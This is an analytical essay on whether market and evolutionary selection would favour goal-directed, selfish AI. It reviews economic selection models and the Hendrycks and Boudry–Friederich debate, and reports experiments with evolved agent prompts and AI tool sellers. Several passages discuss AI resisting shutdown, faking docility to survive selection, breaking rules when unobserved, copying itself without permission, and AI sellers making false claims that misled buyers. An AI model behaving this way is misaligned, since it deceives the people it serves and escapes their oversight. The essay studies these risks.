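Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how firms preserve and copy successful behaviour. If a firm profits without knowing why, its rivals can't tell which of its habits to copy, and the firm itself may drop the important one when it expands. Alchian expected firms to imitate each other and thought a bad copy could improve on the original by accident, but he gave no reason why imitation would preserve what made the original profitable.

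Winter's objection has less force within an AI company, because an exact copy of a model works whether or not anyone understands why. Competitors still have to guess what made the company succeed. They might copy a robotaxi company's sensors when its profits came from choosing a city with wide roads and little rain.

Selection itself can also change the environment. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this literature, describes a model by Nelson and Winter (1982) in which Friedman's conclusion holds. All firms have access to the same technology, prices are fixed, and each firm grows by reinvesting its earnings. The profit maximisers earn most, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate. However, Nelson and Winter saw that the most profitable way to run a firm may change when market conditions do. The first driverless taxis in a city could take the busiest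 routes at high fares. Once there were thousands, fares would fall, and a firm that had profited from expanding early might do better to stop.

Blume and Easley examined this problem in 2002 by letting prices respond to the firms' growth. If the market reached a steady state, only profit maximisers remained in it. But the market didn't always settle, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones along the way. Tjalling Koopmans had warned in 1957 that economists who believed in selection should model the process instead of assuming its result. The same caution applies to P3, because a design that delivers more at today's prices and against today's rivals may not do so after it has spread.

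### A market of tools and agents

A very simple model can show what P3 needs. Let *s* be the agents' share of sales, and let *a* and *b* be the factors by which the sales of agents and tools grow each quarter. The share in the next quarter is

s′ = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

Suppose tools start with 90 units of sales and agents with 10. Agent sales grow by 10% a quarter, so *a* is 1.1, and tool sales stay flat, so *b* is 1. Agents have more than half the market after about 24 quarters, or six years.

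Now give agents a 10% chance each quarter of losing the whole business, perhaps through an accident after which every customer leaves. Their expected growth factor becomes

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.99

Expected sales now shrink by 1% a quarter, although agents that avoid disaster grow as fast as before.

| Quarter | Agent sales, no risk | Share of market | Expected agent sales, 10% risk | Share of expected sales |
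|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10% | 10.0 | 10% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 19% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 16 | 45.9 | 34% | 8.5 | 9% |
| 24 | 98.5 | 52% | 7.9 | 8% |
| 40 | 452.6 | 83% | 6.7 | 7% |

The expected figures are a good guide if there are many agent sellers and they fail independently. If there is only one, it has an 8% chance of surviving for 24 quarters, in which case it sells 98.5 units and has overtaken the tools. Otherwise it sells nothing. Several sellers whose agents run on the same underlying model could be in much the same position, because one serious fault might ruin them all. Anyone who looked only at a survivor would see 10% growth every quarter and no sign of the risk.

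If agents grow at 10% a quarter, the reversal requires a very high risk of ruin. They break even when the chance of ruin is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9% a quarter, which compounds to almost a third each year. With a 1% chance each quarter, they would be expected to pass half the market after 26 quarters instead of 24. If agents grew by only 2% a quarter, a 2% chance of ruin each quarter would cancel the advantage. A small risk therefore matters much more where agents are only slightly better than tools.

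Growth can also conflict with survival over longer periods. In the 1% case, a lone seller would have a 50% chance of ruin within about 17 years, even though its expected sales kept rising. Blume and Easley report that Dutta and Radner found a similar conflict in 1999. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above some limit, and what it retains will eventually be too little to cover a run of losses. Firms that follow other rules can have a chance of surviving indefinitely. So selection could favour caution in the very long run, though investors in AI companies may be unwilling to wait that long.

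The two-type model also leaves out most of what happens in a real market. When one agent seller collapses, its customers may go to another, in which case agents as a type lose nothing. Failures might become rarer as engineers learn from them. Buyers can use tools and agents together, as many large companies already do. The model can't show how often sellers have to pay for harm to outsiders. It also assumes that agents grow by 10%, an advantage that is roughly P2, without explaining why.

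### Which traders keep their money?

The most precise results about market selection concern investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that people with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth if everyone is equally patient and markets are complete. ("Agents" in Sandroni's title means people who trade, not AI systems.) Markets are complete when people can buy or sell a claim on any possible outcome, such as one that pays $1 if it rains in Chicago tomorrow and nothing otherwise.

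A later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, gives each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ p × log(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, *p* is the true probability of each one, and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as those beliefs become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

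Suppose people bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One trader knows that the chance of heads is 0.5, while another believes it is 0.6, and they are equally patient. With natural logarithms, the second trader's error costs

0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

per toss. To see where this comes from, assume that each trader divides their stake in line with their beliefs, which is the best policy for people with logarithmic utility. The accurate trader puts half on heads and half on tails, while the other puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. After heads, the inaccurate trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After tails, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One of each leaves it at 0.96 of its earlier level. After 34 tosses with 17 of each, it has fallen to 0.96¹⁷, which is almost exactly half.

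The error is modest, and the two traders would look about equally good on any one toss. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the expected ratio of their wealth stays the same. But a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves the ratio 4% lower, and over many tosses it nearly always falls.

Patience can make up for bad judgment. If the accurate trader reinvests 95% of her wealth each period and the inaccurate one reinvests 98%, his wealth relative to hers will double about every 65 periods instead of halving every 34. As in Alchian's race, a trader only has to be better than the competition. If nobody is accurate and all are equally patient, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. For example, a trader who puts the probability at 0.6 will ruin one who puts it at 0.7.

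For P3, this is evidence that markets can reward good predictions very strongly, but the theorem doesn't depend on how a trader got them. Someone who reads a forecast from a tool and places the bets by hand has the same survival index as an AI agent with the same beliefs and patience. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect demand for accurate AI, but not to expect markets to favour agents over tools.

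### When nobody can bet against an optimist

Real markets are far from complete, and Blume and Easley use a small example to show how much this matters. Two people save by buying the same asset. One knows it will double her money each period. The other believes it will triple his, and he never learns otherwise. They have the same preferences and save more when they expect a higher return, so she saves a quarter of her wealth each period and he saves three-eighths.

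Both receive the actual return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. If they start equal, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. Her beliefs are correct, and she saves as much as she wants given the true return, but the asset gives her no way to profit from his mistake. If there were also a claim that paid out only when the asset tripled, he would overpay for it and she would sell it to him. Blume and Easley point to a more complicated version in which adding the missing claims makes the optimist vanish.

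An AI company that overestimated the profits from agents might similarly reinvest more than a company that judged them correctly, and take the market from it. Sceptics can bet against some companies by selling borrowed shares, but often can't when a company is private. It is even harder to bet on a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to pay. So investment in a particular kind of AI doesn't establish that the investors have judged its risks well.

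The complete-markets theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. It can still hold if they grow slowly, but Blume and Easley show that it may fail if they grow too fast. Survival then also depends on traders' preferences about consuming now or later, and a trader with worse beliefs can win because of those preferences. The theorem therefore may not apply if AI produces growth like that in Sytsma's Agent World.

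### What survival leaves out

The survival index depends on a trader's patience and beliefs, but not on what the trader wants. If one investor spends her income on hospitals and another spends his on a private army, the index gives neither an advantage as long as they are equally patient and their beliefs are equally accurate. An aim helps or hurts survival only if it affects something the market rewards. For example, a theorem-prover's aim hurts its survival if pursuing it wastes so much electricity that customers leave.

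Survival is also a poor measure of whether people are better off. The freedom to bet that lets accurate traders win also means that people with sincere but mistaken beliefs can bet away almost everything, because in complete markets someone will always take the other side. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank financial markets when people disagree, and describes circumstances in which restricting trade is desirable.

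### Does economic pressure make AI rational?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, thinks competition pushes AI towards rationality, which means choosing the actions that best serve its goals. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argues that military and economic pressures are driving the development of autonomous systems, and that designers will want these systems to be approximately rational. He argues that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and become more efficient. He therefore expects harmful behaviour unless people design the systems very carefully.

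On autonomy, *Autonomous systems are imminent* (Omohundro, 2013) makes the same point about speed as Gwern, also with high-frequency trading as the example. The economics of selection supports this part of the argument fairly well. If speed brings in more business than the resulting accidents destroy, faster systems will spread, even if nobody set out to remove people from the decisions.

The claim about rationality has much less support. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro asks readers to imagine designing Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Mistakes could kill many people, so the designers have a strong motive to optimise it. But this argument is about what designers want and doesn't depend on market selection. Designers can also optimise a system without making it pursue goals of its own. For example, an interceptor could be extremely good at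 hitting rockets and have no plans for anything else.

The results about investors don't fill this gap either. In Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's, every trader is already a rational maximiser with preferences, so the theorems can't show that competition replaces systems without goals with systems that have them. An earlier model of Blume and Easley's, from 1992, let traders follow any rule for saving and investing. The market selected the rule that gave a trader's share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, whether or not that rule was rational. Traders who followed certain rational rules could lose everything to traders whose rules could not be the choices of a rational person.

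The case for drives towards self-protection and resources rests on a different argument again. Omohundro (2008) held that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, because of "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". His argument about resources in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is much the same as the one Benson-Tilsen and Soares later formalised. Whether it is right depends on a system's goals and how well it can plan, so the same question would arise for a robot that had never been offered for sale. Omohundro's argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) doesn't need a market either. He claims there that systems which keep improving themselves will converge on a rational design.

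The survival index gives some support to the idea that markets favour a drive to accumulate. Among traders with equally accurate beliefs, those who reinvest more end up with the wealth, whatever they plan to do with it. If AI systems owned the money they earned, this would favour the ones that saved most. At present the profits go to companies and their shareholders, so the effect depends on how willing they are to reinvest.

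Economists have also started to ask what competition would do if AI systems were already acquisitive, and have reached opposite answers. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, find that the only stable competitive equilibrium in their model reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. Thompson (2025) argues that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even a superintelligent AI that wanted humanity's wealth would not take all of it. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has a reason to treat them better. A single AI with no rivals would still gain from what people produce, so it would do better to leave them able to keep producing.

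Thompson's argument seems to depend on people offering the AI something it can't get more cheaply without them. A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to keep farmers alive, but that reason is much weaker if machines can work the land for less.

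## Would selection produce AI with goals of its own or AI that follows instructions?

The AI systems in Thompson's argument, and in Ely and Szentes's model, are acquisitive from the start. Few customers would knowingly buy such a system, so the argument from market selection needs an account of where acquisitive goals would come from. It relies on P4, that long tasks call for goal-directed behaviour, and on P5, that selection won't reliably make such behaviour safe.

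The term "goal-directed" covers both a delivery robot that finds a way round a fallen tree and one that would fight off anyone who tried to switch it off before it finished its round. Customers want a robot that can get round the tree, and most of the dispute is about whether such a robot would also resist being switched off.

### Does useful work require goals?

The simplest case for P4 is that people buy AI because they want something, so the obvious product is one that pursues the same thing. But customers can get what they want as long as they and the AI together steer toward it. A builder could get a house built by telling a system each morning what to do that day, even if the system never planned past the evening. However, a builder who understands much less than the system adds little by choosing each day's work, and would probably do better to let the system choose. Daily instructions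 aren't obviously safe either, since a very powerful system could do a lot of harm in a day.

A better argument is that a system which searches for whatever achieves a goal can find methods that people would never have thought of. AlphaGo did this in 2016 with the 37th move of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished professional players. But a system might also exceed human performance in other ways, such as reasoning much as a person does for far longer, or staying unsure what its user wants and asking whenever the options differ a lot. Today's reasoning models come fairly close to the first of these, although their developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

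Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect goals, because its mathematical objective is to maximise the total reward a system will ever receive. In practice, developers usually divide training into episodes. If a system being trained to run a simulated company for one year hoards cash for the next, it scores badly and training changes it. This favours systems that pursue profit only in the current year, although a system might learn to pursue profit without learning that later profits don't count.

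The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that advanced AI could seek power, and one of his premises is that people will have strong incentives to build systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. He expects this partly because such systems are useful, and partly because planning may emerge as a by-product of training for something else. If it does, a buyer who preferred a system with no plans of its own might not be able to find a good one.

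An assistant can also pursue a goal very hard only because its user has that goal. If the user gives up on opening a restaurant and decides to write a novel, the assistant drops the restaurant, because its aim was to help the user with either project. An AI that wanted the restaurant for itself would have a reason to prevent the change. Both would look equally goal-directed while negotiating the lease. If P4 means the goal-directedness that both systems share, it is plausible for long and unpredictable tasks, but it then gives little support to P5.

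### How much goal-directedness would people buy?

Katja Grace thinks demand for goal-directed AI may stop well short of utility maximisation, the dangerous kind of goal-directedness. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, she defines utility maximisation as always taking the action that scores best on one fixed measure. Unlike a thermostat, a utility maximiser has a use for almost any resource. Grace imagines a series of thermostats between the two, each doing more than the last to control the temperature. One operates the windows as well as the heating. To keep the room at 68 degrees, a much later one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire.

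She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a true maximiser. Every real system is one, since perfect maximisation would take impossible amounts of computation, but some are much weaker than others. Her example of a weak one is a robot that tidies the house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". None of these rules would lead it to think about improving itself. But it also can't handle situations the rules don't cover, so it is a better counterexample to P4 for housework than for building a bridge.

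Buyers want goal-directedness because it saves them from working out the strategy themselves. But if strong maximisers tend to do things their owners didn't intend, buyers have a reason to stop seeking more of it once the harm from unwanted effects outweighs the value of the extra work. The following invented figures show how this could work for a firm choosing an AI to do its purchasing.

| Purchasing system | Yearly saving | Damage to the firm | Damage to others |
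|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list of rules | $40,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Looks for new suppliers when one fails | $70,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Cuts costs in any way it can find | $90,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would choose the system that looks for new suppliers, which leaves it $60,000 better off. If it pays only for damage to itself, it would choose the ruthless system, which is worth $80,000 to it. AI Impacts likewise concludes, in general terms, that the market will probably choose more agency than is good for society, but that there is no particular reason to expect an extreme amount. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

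Some people expect AI systems to become maximisers even if buyers don't select for this, because a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing pears the same as oranges, its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such attempts succeed more often than they fail, but argues more broadly that pressure toward consistency could exist and still be too weak to matter for a long time.

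### Why competition might favour selfishness

In Grace's account, buyers decide how much agency they want AI systems to have. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would take much of that decision away. He imagines companies that give AI agents broad objectives along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces this limit with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, and can also break the law on the rare occasions when that would be profitable. They earn slightly more, so they spread, and other companies have to relax their own limits or lose business.

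This argument has the same form as Gwern's superset proof, with rules in place of actions. It has a similar gap, because an agent willing to cheat the tax office might also cheat the company that bought it.

Hendrycks expects several traits to spread in this way. A company is more likely to keep an AI that has become part of its daily operations than one that is simple to switch off. An AI that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, particularly if it knows more than the people who judge it. An AI can also use any influence it gains to get more work done and to secure its own position. Hendrycks thinks people will relax their oversight after months without a serious mistake, and that a new generation of AI could eventually take only minutes, leaving little time to notice a bad trend.

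By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. On this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. This makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Many companies already have payroll software that they dislike and can't get rid of, and that software has no goals. A more alarming conclusion would require systems that understand their situation and deliberately keep themselves running, and the survival of hard-to-remove products doesn't establish that selection would produce them.

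His historical evidence is that better AI has tended to be harder to inspect. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing, which made it stronger and much harder to explain. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that AI will become selfish.

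### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Dogs meet them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding.

They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so it is easy to show that AI satisfies them. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild, where male lions kill rivals' cubs and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. When a person decides which animals breed, the result depends on what that person wants.

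Biologists usually count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI is a much clearer case than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. People decide which AI models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Companies also borrow ideas from each other's products, so there are no separate lineages in which small changes could build up.

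Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders deliberately bred vicious dogs, and an AI that an army bred for killing would also be domesticated. This makes their reply stronger against Hendrycks's claim about selfishness than against P5, since breeding will also supply ruthless purchasing agents if customers want them.

A breeder can also select only for observable traits. Darwin wrote that man can act only on "external and visible characters". Potato breeders occasionally produced poisonous varieties because they did not know which genes they were reviving. AI developers are in a similar position with neural networks, with the added problem that a sufficiently capable system could work out what they are selecting for and behave accordingly.

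Boudry and Friederich reply that this makes the argument circular, because a system that fakes docility to protect its own interests must already have such interests. Their objection seems right against the claim that selection creates selfishness out of nothing. It is less convincing if training has already produced a few selfish systems by accident, since selection would then spare the ones that hid their selfishness best. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They do not rule out other disasters involving deceptive AI, but they would not consider those Darwinian.

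### What does training select for?

Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, but he begins with how developers train AI. An animal could pass on its traits only if it lived long enough to reproduce, so evolution shaped its other traits around survival. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors at predicting text or following instructions, without regard to whether the model continues to exist. A developer can also store a model, copy it, or run it for one task and then stop it, whereas an animal's body has to keep working for the animal to survive.

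Drexler concludes that training normally produces "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. He grants that language models can behave in other ways, because they learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and often wanted power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. He thinks such habits are easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context. He bases this argument on how training works and reports no tests of it.

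However, selection continues after training, when customers choose among finished products. A product's persistence can matter at this stage even if training did not select for it, so Hendrycks's hard-to-remove AI would survive. Drexler does consider what the market rewards, and he worries that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media has done by maximising engagement. Hendrycks describes a similar problem in his example of a system that only appears useful.

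Drexler also says that the burden of proof is uneven. The claim that capable AI must become dangerous has to hold for every design, so he needs only some designs that are both capable and controllable to counter it. This works against inevitability, but P5 is about which designs spread, and a safe design must also sell. In his own proposal, some AI systems draw up plans, people choose among them, and other AI systems carry out the chosen plan and monitor the results. Human choice adds expense and delay, so whether the proposal could survive competition depends on whether that choice is worth the expense and delay, as with any other human review.

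### What would make AI go feral?

Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks about one possibility. An animal goes feral when it escapes and starts to choose its own mates, and AI could do something similar. If it did, they think, truly Darwinian competition between AI systems could produce the selfishness he fears. Several changes would move AI in that direction:

- AI systems copy themselves without anyone's permission, as computer viruses do, and the copies differ enough for some to do better than others.
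- They compete for computing power and money on their own account instead of an owner's.
- They design their successors faster than people can check the designs. Hendrycks expects the systems least bound by their original programming to change fastest and drift furthest.
- People still make the formal decision about what to copy, but they no longer know enough about the products to choose between them.

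Boudry and Friederich say the main danger is losing control over copying. They add that even feral AI might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. This might not be much better for people, since the systems would plan by their own criteria.

The exchange continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Boudry replied that AI was domesticated and "not yet" a Darwinian threat, and the three answered that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition. In *Philosophy of Science*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argued instead that evolutionary AI is dangerous, but not because of selfishness. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, cite all of these papers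 and complain that the debate has been largely abstract, so they bred AI agents to observe the results.

### Twenty calculators

Each run of the experiment had 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, all the agents had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. A run lasted 25 rounds, and Pilgrim and colleagues did ten runs under each of three conditions.

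In the two market conditions, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer they submitted, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token they produced (a short piece of text, often part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The third condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

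At the start, the two markets were about equally harsh. In one, an agent that got 37% of its answers right lost an average of 215 units a round after earnings and fines, and in the other, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209. Either agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
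| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing in it rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so when the market removed the agents that used the most tokens, it also removed most of the accurate ones. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong where there was no selection.

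The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, describes this effect. If copies are exact, then

change in average accuracy = Cov(fitness, accuracy) / average fitness

where fitness is the number of copies each agent leaves and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the less accurate agents leave more copies. Take four agents that use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and are right 0%, 20%, 60% and 80% of the time. The market removes the two most expensive agents and replaces them with copies of the two cheapest, so the four fitnesses are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The covariance is −30 percentage points and average fitness is 1. Average accuracy falls from 40% to 10%, although the market looked only at tokens.

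By the end, agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market had instructions to double-check their calculations. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

Accuracy rose by 29 points even without selection, about half the rise in the accuracy market, so selection may not explain all of that market's improvement. With only ten runs, the rise without selection could be chance (adjusted p = 0.117), but it could also mean that a language model tends to make a prompt more thorough whenever it rewrites one. Selection probably contributed, since the final difference between 94% in the accuracy market and 67% without selection was statistically significant. The token market ended at 10% accuracy despite any tendency towards more thorough prompts.

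The result is worrying for P5 because the researchers had complete control of reproduction, which made these agents as domesticated as AI can be. The market still selected calculators that were wrong nine times out of ten, because nobody had rewarded correct answers. Real customers would notice such errors in a calculator but perhaps not in a legal summary, and most companies do pay for tokens.

The experiment can't show whether selection creates goals. The agents had no memory, got no feedback, and weren't told about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy, so they couldn't have schemed to survive. As with Alchian's businessmen, the population adapted without anyone in it trying to. Pilgrim and colleagues also used one model and one kind of problem, and chose a pair of traits they already knew to be linked. It remains unknown whether other traits, such as persistence at long tasks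 and resistance to being switched off, are linked in the same way.

An earlier experiment suggests that the answer may differ between models. Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game in which they could donate to one another. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no condition without selection, so the changes might have come from the way each model wrote new strategies rather than from selection.

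### Does planning win customers?

The arithmetic problems took one step each, so they did not test P4. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) comes closer to testing it with a simulated job market, in which language-model agents competed for freelance work over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could bid for jobs or give up the income and train to improve its skills. Clients chose between bids based on price and reputation, and nobody could see anyone's true skill.

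Eight language models competed against two fixed programs, which resemble Grace's rule-following robot. One program, for instance, always bid 90% of the client's budget and trained on a set schedule. Seven of the eight models won more of the market than either program. The best model took 15.0%, compared with 7.1% and 5.2% for the programs. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which took 3.7%, less than either program.

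Chiu and colleagues then gave some agents a prompt that told them to assess their own skills, think about their rivals and plan over many rounds. All the language-model agents in this test used GPT-5. Those with the prompt averaged 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with one of two standard prompts. In a separate test, variants with the planning instructions averaged 13.9% and variants without them averaged 11.1%. When work became scarce in a simulated recession, the agents with the full prompt trained in 25.3% of rounds instead of 8.9%, then went back to bidding when budgets recovered.

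This is reasonable evidence for P4. Agents that steered toward a distant result and adapted to setbacks won business, at least when the task was to run a small business. But the researchers supplied the goal, and the agents pursued it because of a prompt that anyone could have deleted. The main experiments also simulated the work itself, using a number for skill to determine the quality of each job.

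How much the agents' planning benefited clients depended on how clients paid. Under a flat fee, an agent earned the same for a bad job as for a good one, apart from the effect on its reputation. When Chiu and colleagues linked pay to quality, clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other and generally trained less.

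### Sellers that follow instructions

An AI can do what its owner asks and still harm others. El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned language models to win over audiences in competitive settings. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Toolflation* that the models became more deceptive, and Pilgrim and colleagues report a general increase in harmful behaviour. The training rewarded approval, much as Drexler fears markets will.

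Tang and colleagues did no extra training. They took ten real software tools advertised as supplying data from Amazon and ten advertised as doing the same for Instagram, and ran each tool to find which of its platform's 360 questions it could answer. They then gave each tool an AI seller, which could rewrite the tool's short description before each of 19 rounds. The seller could see what its tool returned, as well as its rivals' descriptions and sales. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. AI buyers chose a tool for each question using only the descriptions.

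The researchers tried five models as sellers, and under all of them the descriptions came to promise more data that the tools usually failed to deliver. Four models exaggerated mildly. On Amazon, the average description went from 0.4 false promises to between 0.9 and 1.6, and buyers did about as well as before, partly because the longer lists of features helped them to tell the good tools apart. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the number rose to 5.6. The sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly identical, and the buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, when choosing at random would have given 28%. (The study comes from Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, so it is hardly a rival's attack on Gemini.)

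In the markets where sellers used Gemini, tools that could answer almost nothing went from no sales to between a quarter and two-fifths of the total. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Hendrycks's prediction that deceptive agents will win. No seller went out of business or was copied, so there was no selection among them. All ten sellers in a market also used the same model, so the study can't show whether a dishonest model would have taken customers from an honest one.

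The sellers also didn't need goals of their own. They did what the vendors asked, and the harm fell on buyers they never dealt with. When Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the sellers exaggerated only mildly. But the vendor decides whether to include that sentence, and a vendor with a bad tool has a reason to leave it out. The marketplace is better placed to help, because it can see what each tool returns and could publish the results beside the tool's description.

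## Are buyers and investors choosing machines that act physically?

The calculators, freelancers and data sellers in these experiments worked only on computers, so actual purchases are a better guide to whether buyers want machines that act physically. But investors are only betting on future customers, and buyers can cancel orders. Even a delivered robot may be used only as a display in a lobby. Productive use is the best evidence, but figures for it are the hardest to find.

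### Five million factory robots

Ordinary industrial robots were in productive use long before the current boom in AI. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Installation is good evidence of use here, because carmakers have no reason to keep thousands of idle welding arms.

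Nearly all the recent growth was in China. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 installations worldwide in 2024. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20%, which implies about 295,000 in 2024. That leaves about 247,000 for the rest of the world in 2024, and about the same in 2025. Installations rose in the United States and India but fell in Japan and Germany.

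Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese demand came mainly from makers of electronics (96,400 robots), cars (78,900) and metal goods and machinery (78,700). The president of the International Federation of Robotics credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The current five-year plan also directs AI research towards physical applications, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). These purchases may well be profitable, but the policy makes it hard to say how much of the growth would have come from market selection alone.

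The use of industrial robots still has a lot of room to grow. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has about one for every nine.

Industrial robots are good evidence for P1 and P2, because factories buy them to change matter and nobody approves each weld. They are much weaker evidence for P4, because by the definition used here a typical arm is hardly more goal-directed than a thermostat. It repeats movements that an engineer programmed, and if a part arrives in the wrong place, it may weld at the programmed spot and miss it.

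Robots that carry goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals are somewhat more adaptable, since many can steer around a person in the way. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21%. That figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true total is probably higher. In the United States, most customers now rent these robots as a service, which makes it easier to stop paying for one that doesn't work.

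The same sample includes sales of 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household chores, and 8,400 surgical robots, up 57%. Most surgical robots move only as a surgeon directs, so a physical machine can sell well while under human control.

### Where do investors put their money?

Investors have put far more into AI that stays in software than into AI that acts physically. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the following figures for private investment in AI companies in 2025, which totalled $344.7 billion.

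| Focus of the company | Private investment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion |
| Defence | $5.3 billion |
| Drones | $1.4 billion |

Robotics, autonomous vehicles and drones together received about $17.2 billion, or 5% of the total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, five times as much as all the robotics companies combined.

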